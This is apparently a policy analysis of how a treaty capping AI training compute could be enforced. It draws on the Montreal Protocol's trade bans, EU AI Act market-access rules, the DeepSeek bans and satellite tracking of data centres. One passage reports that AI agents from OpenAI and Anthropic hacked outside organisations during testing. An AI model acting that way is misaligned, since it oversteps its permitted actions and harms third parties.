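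| Technology and aid | Members discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and give no new subsidies or loans for such exports | Recycling equipment and substitutes were exempt |
| Exemption | Bans need not apply to a non-party that a meeting of members finds in full compliance and that reports its data | Colombia used it |

The product list had six categories, including car air conditioners, refrigerators, most aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. Members never drew up lists for the chemicals they added later, because the main producers had joined by then and the chemicals would be gone before a ban could start.

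The ban on products made with CFCs would have covered anything from circuit boards to frozen food. An expert panel found that some of these products carried traces of CFCs that a laboratory could detect at great expense. Electronics cleaned with CFCs carried none. The panel concluded that the cost of checking far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer, and the protocol's members agreed.

That clause may still have had its intended effect. Robert Reinstein negotiated the trade articles for the United States. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that records American diplomats' memories, he said he wanted the third ban because of semiconductors. He said all three bans were meant to show countries like South Korea that they would not profit from staying out. South Korea joined in 1992, a year before the members gave up on the third ban.

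### Who answers for an export

The negotiators also disagreed about what to count against each country's limit. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40 percent of their output, so they could have met a limit by cutting exports, leaving their foreign customers short. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports. Over dinner, Reinstein and a European colleague settled on limiting both. They had a Swedish delegate propose it because neither of them was allowed to.

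From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their consumption of a controlled substance. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30, of which 10 went to a non-party. Its consumption would have counted as 90 tonnes under the old rule and 100 under the new one. Exporters therefore had a reason to press their customers to join.

A cap on national computing power could borrow this rule directly. If a member shipped 30,000 chips to a non-party, the chips would still count toward the member's total. This would fix the main weakness of a host basis, under which chips stop counting toward any member's total once they leave the members' territory. It would not help with a cap on single training runs, which sets no national total for exported chips to count toward.

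### Why joining pays once enough others have joined

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett argues that trade bans can change what each country gains from joining a treaty. A border tax can offset the advantage of firms in countries without limits, but a country would still do better by staying out and letting others accept limits. A ban severe enough to make staying out unattractive removes that incentive, and if it works, it never has to be imposed.

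In a simple example, ten identical countries are considering a compute cap. Each earns $1 billion a year from its trade with each of the other nine. Joining costs a country $5 billion a year in lost business. Each country that joins makes all ten safer, which is worth $2 billion to each.

Without a trade ban, a country that joins pays $5 billion and gains $2 billion in safety for itself, so it loses $3 billion whatever the others do. No country joins, even though each would get $20 billion in safety for its $5 billion if all ten did. Now suppose a ban stops members and outsiders from trading with each other. A country's annual result then depends on how many of the other nine have joined.

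| Others that have joined | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 18 | 16 |
| 9 | 24 | 18 |

If seven other countries have joined, a country that joins gets $7 billion from trade with them and $16 billion in safety from the eight members, less the $5 billion cost, for a net $18 billion. If it stays out, it gets $2 billion from trade with the other two outsiders and $14 billion in safety, or $16 billion in total. The tipping point is six other members, above which every country does better inside and below which every country does better outside. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the same process in the ozone treaty, where the market left to outsiders shrank as more countries joined.

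The difficulty is getting more than six countries to join. Full membership and no membership are both stable outcomes, and negotiations start with no members. The usual solution is to require a minimum number of ratifications. If the treaty has no effect until eight countries have ratified it, the first to sign risk nothing. Once it takes effect, none of the eight gains by leaving, and the other two gain by joining. Miotti's draft, which has no trade ban, requires only two ratifications. If the ban described here took effect with two members, each would be $10 billion a year better off outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol required eleven ratifications from countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled.

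Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested a related game in the laboratory. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to the public good. In the other, linking required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Players tried linking more often in the first version but coordinated more successfully in the second, which left them better off overall. In their model, linking is also less likely to help if outsiders can retaliate. A country denied chips could, for example, withhold the rare earth metals that members' factories need.

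The example assumes identical countries, so its tipping point depends only on how many join. For chips, it matters more which countries join. An agreement that included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would control nearly all the supply of advanced chips outside China, while fifty other countries together would control almost none. A chip treaty should therefore take effect once its members account for a set share of chip production, as the ozone treaty did with consumption.

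### Did the bans bring countries in?

South Korea offers the best evidence that the bans encouraged countries to join. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have supplied itself. It also expected the cost of adapting to be much higher than any aid it would receive. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers. The OECD lists other reasons for joining, including technical help, a grace period for developing countries and clear signals from multinational companies that they would stop using CFCs.

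The strongest evidence that the trade bans were not enough comes from India and China. Both had large home markets and could have made the chemicals themselves, and they made clear that they would join only if rich countries paid. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the London meeting of 1990, which created a fund to cover the extra costs of compliance. The fund's initial budget for 1991 to 1993 was $160 million, and donors added $80 million when India and China joined. Membership then rose quickly. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, had not joined.

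According to the OECD, the fund first brought in the big countries, which left such a small market outside the protocol that the bans then persuaded nearly everyone else to join. That fits the tipping argument well, but it also means that the bans alone might not have brought in enough countries to reach the tipping point.

Statistical studies disagree on whether countries ratified because others did. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners, and concluded that most acted without regard to what others did. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled the dates of ratification as moves in a game between governments. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, Wagner found that early joiners caused others to join because of the trade restriction. Wagner's approach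 is closer to Barrett's theory, because the pressure on an outsider comes from the whole market it stands to lose, which a test based on its largest partners could miss. Still, if trade had been the main motive for most countries, the 2003 study would probably have found some trace of it.

Other explanations don't rely on the trade bans. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* cites an easily understood danger (skin cancer), agreement among scientists, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Barrett adds that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed.

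Cheap substitutes were partly a result of the treaty, though. DuPont, the largest American CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that the treaty's restrictions substantially increased research on alternatives. In 1989, DuPont expected methods without fluorocarbons to replace 32 percent of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it expected 49 percent.

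The comparison with AI is weakest on substitutes. A new refrigerant that spared the ozone layer solved the problem, but the nearest substitute for compute is a better training method, which would let a haven build the same dangerous model with fewer chips. Denying chips to outsiders gives them a reason to look for such methods.

### The same clauses applied to chips

| Ozone treaty | Compute agreement |
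|---|---|
| Ban on exporting the chemicals to non-parties | No sales to non-parties of AI chips, the fast memory they need, or the machines that make either |
| Ban on importing the chemicals | No purchases of AI chips made in non-parties |
| Ban on products containing them | The same bans for servers and other equipment with the chips inside |
| Possible ban on products made with them | Refusal of AI models trained above the cap in non-parties |
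| Limits on technology and aid | No chip designs, engineers' services, loans or insurance for large clusters in non-parties |
| Exemption for non-parties in compliance | Chips for a non-party that keeps to the cap and admits inspectors |

The MIRI draft already contains the first row, as a presumption against sales. The second row matters only if a non-party makes its own chips, in which case it would deprive that industry of customers and slow its growth. The third row needs to cover both imports and exports, whereas the ozone treaty banned only imports of products such as refrigerators. AI chips usually ship inside servers, so a ban on loose chips alone would be very easy to avoid.

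The Montreal Protocol only discouraged exports of technology to non-parties, which would be too weak a rule for chipmaking machines. A haven's supply of a few thousand chips will run down, but a haven with its own chip factory may eventually need nothing from member countries.

Another provision worth copying is in the amended text of UNEP's *Article 4*, which treats a country that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical. Members of a compute agreement will have to lower their thresholds as training methods improve, and some may refuse. Under a similar rule, a member that refused would lose access to the chips covered by the new threshold, and the others would not have to expel it.

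### Where the supply of chips is easier to control

CFCs were cheap and simple to make. A Belgian chemist had produced them by 1892, and South Korea raised its self-sufficiency in them by 16 percentage points in a single year. No country could expand its own production of advanced AI chips that way, because they depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Three more companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. A few governments could therefore enforce a chip ban at a few factories, which would take far less cooperation than enforcing it at every port.

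By the late 1990s, smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year. A false label was often enough, because members of the Montreal Protocol could still trade recycled chemicals and supply developing countries. The members responded in 1997 by agreeing to license every import and export of the chemicals. Chip sellers could go further by recording each chip at the factory, which nobody could do with a gas.

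The advantage may not last. Ansari argues that the period in which so few companies make advanced chips is ending. Meters built into the chips would let a seller check on them after delivery, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also warns that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely the bottlenecks are to loosen.

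### Where it is harder

A chip keeps working for years, whereas an old refrigerator leaks and its owner needs a continuing supply of CFCs to refill it. A non-party that had 20,000 H100s when the ban began could train a model at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours, and then train another.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries more than two years between its signing and the first ban on imports from non-parties, and more than five before the ban on exports to them. That was long enough for factories to adapt, but a country that expected to lose access to chips would use a similar delay to stockpile them. A chip agreement should therefore restrict sales from the day governments sign it, or even from the day they announce the talks.

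The second weakness is China. Huawei and other Chinese companies design AI chips, and Chinese factories make them without ASML's most advanced machines. If China stayed outside the agreement, it would have a home market large enough to support its own industry, as it and India did during the ozone talks. Trade bans did not bring those two countries in, and chip denial would probably not bring China in either. China could also supply other non-parties, so countries that left the agreement would get worse chips rather than none. If China were a member, denying chips to non-parties would be very effective, because no other country could replace the members' combined supply.

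The Montreal Protocol needed no rule about remote use, because a refrigerator can't run on CFCs that stay in another country. But a developer in a non-party can rent chips in a member's data centre. This greatly reduces the pressure on the developer's government to join, even if inspectors hold the developer to the cap. The US export controls of October 2022 restricted chip sales but not renting. An agreement that withholds chips to get countries to join would need to cover renting from the start, and to decide how much ordinary, permitted computing to deny outsiders.

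### How the Chemical Weapons Convention grades its restrictions

The Montreal Protocol applies the same kind of trade ban to each group of chemicals, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three lists with different rules for trade with non-parties. Members may not send non-parties anything on the first list, which includes nerve agents. Until April 2000, they could sell non-parties chemicals on the second list, which are dangerous but have some industrial uses, if they obtained a certificate. Members may now trade these chemicals only with one another, except in products with low concentrations. They may still sell non-parties chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in bulk, if the buyer's government certifies who will use them and for what purpose, and that nobody will pass them on.

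For chips, the strictest rule could cover the leading AI processors and their memory, and certificates could cover gaming cards and older processors. This would be milder than the MIRI draft, which would make non-members ask permission for chips of the kind found in ordinary phones and laptops. A certificate names the user, which gives members some information that a rule based only on destination would not. But the haven's government signs the certificate, and it may not want to find out who is using the chips.

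The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Losing access to a few industrial chemicals has evidently not outweighed their military and political reasons for staying out. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. Trade bans seem to work on countries that stay out for commercial reasons, as South Korea might have done with the Montreal Protocol. A government that wanted powerful AI for its armed forces would be much harder to persuade.

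### Discrimination under trade law

A ban on trade with non-parties appears to conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty of the World Trade Organization. Article I requires members to give one another's goods equally favourable treatment, and Article XI forbids most bans on imports and exports. Article XX allows exceptions, including for measures necessary to protect human life and measures to conserve natural resources, but a government that uses these exceptions must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries "where the same conditions prevail".

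Reinstein says the negotiators wrote the exemption for complying non-parties to meet that condition. Under it, a country could lose trade for failing to comply, but not merely because it had not signed. Reinstein remembers only Colombia using the exemption. UNEP lists a decision on Colombia and others on countries that had not ratified later amendments. The OECD had found no formal trade dispute over the treaty by 1997, but this is weaker support than it sounds because few countries remained outside the treaty to bring one.

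A ban on chip sales would be harder to justify under the exceptions in trade law than the Montreal Protocol's ban. Computing power is not a natural resource, so members would have to argue that the ban was necessary to protect human life. Trade panels have rejected that defence where a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. A complainant could argue that members should sell the chips under inspection instead. That objection would be much weaker if the agreement offered such sales to any non-party willing to accept inspection.

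Members could also rely on Article XXI, which lets a government protect its essential security interests in an "emergency in international relations". A panel ruled in 2019 that it could review a government's use of this exception, though governments have often claimed that they alone can judge when it applies. China brought a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. If China joined the agreement, the most likely opponent would be gone, and members could point out that they had accepted the same limits themselves, which the United States can't say of its own controls. A ban on rented computing would fall under a separate agreement with its own list of exceptions, because rented computing is a service.

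### The objection from countries denied chips

Developing countries told the ozone negotiators that they had not caused the problem and should not have to slow their growth to solve it. The treaty gave a developing country ten extra years to comply if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person. Rich countries paid these countries' extra costs of complying, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. Rich and poor countries each have seven seats on the committee that spends the money, and if members can't agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group.

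A country denied AI chips would have a stronger complaint than one denied CFCs. Companies could find substitutes for CFCs, but a hospital or university that needs AI chips has no good alternative, and nearly everything it does with them is harmless. The governments refusing the sale would also be the ones whose companies had created the danger. Barrett asks who should decide what a country ought to do and how severely to punish it for refusing, and warns that harsh trade measures behind an unfair treaty may only provoke a trade war. South-East Asian reactions to American chip rules suggest that countries would resent being denied chips.

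The ban is defensible only if membership is a fair offer. The MIRI draft would give members supervised chips and access to shared clusters, which addresses part of the complaint, but it also gives the United States and China control of the council. A committee divided like the ozone fund's would slow the two powers somewhat and make refusing to join harder to justify. The grace period is harder to copy, because an agreement based on the fear of a single catastrophic training run could not let poorer countries exceed the limit for ten years. If the agreement capped national totals, however, it could give countries with little computing power per person room to grow.

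The OECD found that some countries had quickly acquired capacity to make the banned chemicals so they could claim more compensation for closing it. A compute fund that paid governments to give up large clusters would give them a reason to build some first. Payments should therefore depend on the clusters each country had on a date before the negotiations began.

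## Market-access rules: refusing AI models trained outside the agreement

Chip bans try to stop anyone from building a cluster in a haven. Members of a compute agreement could also ban the sale in their markets of any model whose developer broke the cap to train it. They could do this without the haven's consent and without controlling the chip supply. They would only need to control access to a market where developers want to sell, so this tool suits countries that buy a lot of AI and make few chips.

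Market-access rules work only by reducing what developers expect to earn. A developer who thinks the lost sales will make a training run unprofitable may never start it. If the run goes ahead, refusing to buy the model doesn't make it less dangerous.

MIRI has proposed banning imports of AI models trained outside the agreement. The closest rule already in force is the European Union's AI Act, which sets conditions for selling a model in the EU, wherever the model was developed.

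### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The extra duties for models with systemic risk start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, wherever the model was trained. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will.

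None of this limits training compute. A company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in a haven, meet its duties and sell the model in Paris. The threshold is also ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, so a training run could use several times that ceiling without triggering the extra duties. The EU would have to add a condition that a model can be sold only if its training run stayed within the cap.

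The Act already places one requirement on training done abroad. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining. Under the European Commission's *Recital 106*, this applies to every provider in the EU market "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which it copied the material. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that the aim is to prevent regulatory arbitrage. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* adds that the recital extends only the policy requirement to copying abroad, not the separate duty to publish a summary of the training data.

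This is a shaky precedent. A recital explains a law and does not create duties by itself, and copyright law normally applies only within a country's borders, so copying done legally in Japan does not infringe French copyright. A compute rule should be in an operative article and worded as a condition for selling in the EU, since the EU has a much better claim to regulate its own market than to regulate a data centre in Asia.

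Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documents and answers questions from the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The regulator can question the representative without help from the haven's government, but the representative can pass on only what the developer has disclosed.

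### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The measures in *Article 93* (European Commission) include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

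The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models still began on the original date.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests asked providers of the most advanced models around the world about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A regulator with a large market can therefore question foreign developers without a treaty, but it may not get full answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the office reportedly found them insufficient.

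Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating those two companies because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during testing. Lawyers said the Act's exemption for research covers testing. If they are right, the Act's conditions for sale do not apply to models that are still in development or that their developer never intends to sell.

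The AI Office is also small for the job. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from the company's blog. A developer in a haven would be unlikely to disclose an illegal training run.

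### Certifying countries instead of models

A regulator would have less to investigate if it could judge countries instead of individual models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify the countries that adopt and enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

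To earn a certificate, a country would have to license models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The MIRI draft uses 10^24 FLOP as a ceiling, but here models above it would only need a licence. Governments that couldn't monitor their own companies could ask the organisation to do it, which might suit Malaysia.

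The proposal is modeled on aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. If a country falls short, the FAA can bar all of that country's airlines from operating in the United States, without inspecting each one. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, measures countries against 11 outcomes and puts those with weak results on a grey or black list.

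The aviation precedent is the stronger of the two. In the shell-company experiments, almost half of the responding firms failed to carry out the identity checks on company owners that the task force's standards require. Aircraft are also easier to check than AI models, because an aircraft has to land where officials can see its registration, while a model can serve customers from anywhere.

Each government would usually prefer to leave a costly trade ban to the others. Trager and colleagues propose a good solution, certifying a country only if it writes the ban into its own law. A government that dropped the ban would then lose its own access to the other markets. Trager and colleagues concede that this could backfire if one of the largest markets left, because others might follow.

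The import ban covers AI services and also goods from uncertified countries "whose supply chains embody AI", so it could apply to a car that engineers designed with a haven's model. Customs officers couldn't tell which cars were designed this way, and members of the ozone treaty abandoned a similar ban on products made with CFCs. A compute agreement's import ban should probably cover only models and the services that run on them.

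Few countries have a law they could easily adapt to refuse AI models because of their training compute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the EU and South Korea use a numerical trigger for general-purpose models. Most of the others that define such models rely on a written description or the kind of content a model produces, so they would need a new rule.

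### What the bans on DeepSeek achieved

Several governments have already restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The table draws on a list by Insurance Journal (2026) and, for the latest American measure, on *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026).

| Government | Measure | Limits and results |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025 | Service returned in late April |
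| Italy | Blocked the app in January 2025 over personal data | A separate consumer case ended with binding commitments |
| Germany | Asked Apple and Google in June 2025 to remove the app | Relied on the two companies |
| Australia, Taiwan, Czech Republic, Netherlands | Banned government use in 2025 | Private use continued |
| United States | Ordered civilian agencies in July 2026 to remove DeepSeek and products developed with it | Private use continued |

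South Korea's suspension is the most encouraging case. DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected some of the country's privacy rules, and the service returned in under three months. But Fortune (2025) reported that people who already had the app could keep using it. In Italy, DeepSeek first claimed that EU law did not cover its apps, according to Kowatek's *DeepSeek*. It later made commitments to the Italian competition authority. The two disputes involved different laws, but the company eventually dealt with a regulator in a market it wanted.

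The American order became public in October. It covers 102 agencies, but ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) notes that there was no public sign that any of them used DeepSeek. Any real effect would therefore have to come from companies that follow the government's lead. Six weeks is too short a time to judge the order's effect, but experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect it to influence software firms and cloud providers. Experts quoted in a Chinese state newspaper article, Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026), predict that it will not curb Chinese models' global reach.

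These governments objected to where DeepSeek stores data and who might see it, not to how it trained its models. They could easily establish where the data was stored, because DeepSeek's privacy policy says it keeps users' data in China. A regulator enforcing a compute cap would have to establish how much compute was used to train a model, which users can't see and the developer has strong reasons to hide.

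### Proving how and where a developer trained a model

The information a regulator needs depends on the cap. If the agreement bans every run above 10^24 FLOP, the regulator only needs to know how much compute the run used. If the agreement allows larger runs with a licence, or only in certified countries, the regulator also needs to know where the run took place.

A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the file's size is not enough to work out how much compute was used in training. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the MIRI ceiling. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the ceiling, and produces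 a file of the same size. The second model should do better in tests, but better training methods would also raise a model's scores.

Trager and colleagues want regulators to be able to check that a project ran on the hardware its developer declared. They cite a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model during training and the developer keeps a log of the data and settings. An inspector can then rerun randomly chosen parts of the training and check that the results match the fingerprints. Faking such a log should be very hard, because each step has to lead to the next and the last step has to produce the exact weights of the model on sale.

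Repeating part of a training run shows how the developer trained the model, but not where, since the arithmetic is the same wherever the chips are. To establish the location, inspectors need records from chips they can identify, which they can't get from a haven. The agreement could instead make the seller responsible for proving where the model was trained, and ban the sale of any model without a verified log from registered chips. An honest developer in a member country could provide this log, but a developer in a haven could not.

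The most serious loophole in this scheme is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. A company could train a huge model in a haven, use it to generate training data, and then train a small model on that data at home, within the cap and with a genuine log. The small model would gain some of the large one's ability. American officials already accuse DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, which China denies. A recital of the AI Act counts the compute spent on generating training data, but it does not clearly include the compute used to train the model that generates it. A cap would need to count both, and inspectors would have to check where the data came from as well as the chips.

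### Open weights

Import rules work by blocking sales, but developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and one copy that crosses the border is enough to supply everyone else. DeepSeek's models are mostly free and, as Chan reports, widely available in the United States. The July order to federal agencies did not remove them from private computers.

A member government could ban the use of a model trained outside the agreement, but would struggle to enforce the ban. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Nine H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it. The MIRI draft would require registration only for more than 16 H100s, so a company could run the model in its own office without being inspected.

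An import ban would make open releases harder to finance. Companies that publish a model's weights still have to pay for the cluster that trained it, and they usually hope to earn money from paid access, cloud services or later models. A ban would reduce income from all three. Large businesses would also avoid an illegal model, even if students and hobbyists did not. But the ban would do little against a developer whose costs a government or a rich patron was willing to cover.

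### Making a refusal stick

The simplest way to enforce the rule is to make every seller sign a declaration of how much compute it used and where. But the penalty for a false declaration has to exceed what the seller gains by lying. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI a year, $4 billion of it in member countries. If it admits that it broke the cap, it loses the $4 billion. If it lies and the regulator finds out after a year, a fine at the AI Act's rate of 3 percent of worldwide revenue comes to $300 million, so the developer still keeps $3.7 billion in revenue that it would have lost by telling the truth. To deter lying, the penalty would have to take all the revenue from the illegal model and shut the developer's other models out of the market for several years. Company officers should also be personally liable.

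Staff would expose some lies. Hundreds of people may work on a large model, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes. Employees who live in a haven may be afraid to use it unless members also offer them protection.

Members could also make deployers (companies that use a model in their own products) liable. A bank or hospital can't audit a training run, so it would need a public register of approved models. A list of banned models would not be enough, because anyone can slightly alter a banned file and rename it. Such rules are difficult to apply further down the supply chain. The American order covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these are hard to track.

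Cloud companies, app stores and payment firms are fewer and easier to supervise than individual users. A member country could forbid them to host an unapproved model, list its app or process its subscriptions. Customers could still reach a server in the haven through a private network and pay in cryptocurrency, but most businesses would not want to buy a service that way. These measures would therefore do much more to keep an unapproved model out of ordinary commerce than to prevent all use of it in the country.

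### How much revenue is at stake

Alphabet, which develops the Gemini models, offers a rough guide because it reports revenue by region. In 2024, 49 percent of its revenue came from the United States, 29 percent from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 16 percent from Asia and the Pacific, and 6 percent from the rest of the Americas. Most of this revenue came from advertising, so an AI developer's split could be quite different.

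The estimates below also rely on guesses about how each region's revenue is split among countries. They assume that the EU brings in 60 percent of its region's revenue and Britain 25 percent, that Japan, South Korea and Australia together bring in 55 percent of their region's, and that Canada brings in half of the last group's revenue.

| Members | Share of revenue in their markets |
|---|---|
| EU and South Korea | About 19 percent |
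| EU, South Korea, Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada | About 36 percent |
| The same countries and the United States | About 85 percent |

Suppose a model trained in a haven could earn $10 billion worldwide and would cost $3 billion to train and run. The second group of countries could cut its revenue to $6.4 billion by refusing it, which would still leave a large profit. If the United States joined them, revenue would fall to $1.5 billion and the developer would lose money. As with chips, the effect depends mostly on whether the United States takes part. It has not even signed the Paris Call, so the first two rows are more realistic for now.

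The estimate may also overstate the lost sales. A model trained above the cap would probably be better than anything sold legally, so customers in other countries might pay more for it. If the agreement had only a few members, developers might leave their markets instead of complying. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. A Chinese company with a large home market would have an even smaller share of its sales at stake.

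### Developers who do not need customers

A developer can also profit from a model without selling access to it. It could use the model to trade shares, or to write software and design drugs that it then sells. It could also use the model for AI research, and so build a better model with less compute. Members would see the company's new products, but nothing would show which model had helped make them.

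Governments depend even less on sales. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services from their proposal, because they expect arms control to take longer than civilian regulation. They also expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector, which makes civilian AI a reasonable place to start. But a haven could call its cluster a defence project, and a certificate that covers only civilian AI would not require the haven to let anyone check.

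An import ban threatens a country with the loss of foreign sales, but a government that wants a powerful model for its own use may already be willing to forbid those sales. Chan reports that in October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of some advanced AI models.

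## Whether a large AI cluster is easier to find than hidden money

Members of a compute agreement can't deny chips to a cluster or refuse the models it trains until they know the cluster exists. Tax offices had the same problem with foreign bank accounts, and for decades they knew very little about them. A cluster should be easier to find than an account because it is a building full of machinery that gives off heat. How much easier depends mostly on the size of the training run the agreement is meant to stop.

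### What outsiders learned about Colossus 2

In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its IT power, the electricity available for computing equipment, at 946 megawatts. Its chips have the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s. In October a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook it in power, with about 1,037 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 still has more computing capacity.

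Outsiders could follow the project long before it had any chips. Satellite images showed land clearing at the end of February 2025, and Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse there in March. In a September image, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers (boxes with fans that carry heat away), which could support about 200 megawatts. The gas turbines stood across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. They looked connected by 19 October, and Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to about then. Baxtel's data centre directory entry, *xAI*, records a $659 million building permit filed by March 2026.

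The figure of 946 megawatts comes mainly from the company's stock-market filing, which listed three batches of chips with about 210, 220 and 400 megawatts of server power, or 830 in total. Epoch AI added 14 percent for networking and other equipment. It then checked the result against the images, which showed enough cooling equipment to support about 850 megawatts and enough turbines for about 900. A developer in a haven might never publish such a filing, but in this case the images alone would have given nearly the same estimate.

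Images can also reveal equipment missing from official records. When campaign groups sued over the Mississippi turbines in April 2026, they believed there were 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and the data company Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar gap at the older Colossus 1 site, where xAI had permits for 15 turbines but aerial photographs showed 35.

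The same report compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

### How far off the estimates can be

About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Methodology*. For Colossus 2, that means a range of 680 to 1,320 megawatts. Estimates based only on cooling equipment could in theory be wrong by a factor of two, but in practice they have come to between 77 and 118 percent of the figures available for comparison. They also depend on analysts identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI's analysts once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, too much for a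 building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Computing capacity is harder to estimate than power because the chips are indoors. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu was cut from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, because analysts had revised their view of which chips were inside. The estimate of its power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. An agreement that capped national totals would therefore need delivery records as well as pictures. Without those records, the estimate of a country's total could change by almost half when analysts revised their view of which chips it used.

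Even so, outsiders can monitor a site in a country that offers them little help. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI studied another Huawei data centre, in Inner Mongolia, and used blurred fan blades, water vapour above the cooling towers and parked cars to judge whether each building was running.

### How small a forbidden run can be

Colossus 2 is a poor guide to the clusters that a low cap would have to catch. The time a training run takes is

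days = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

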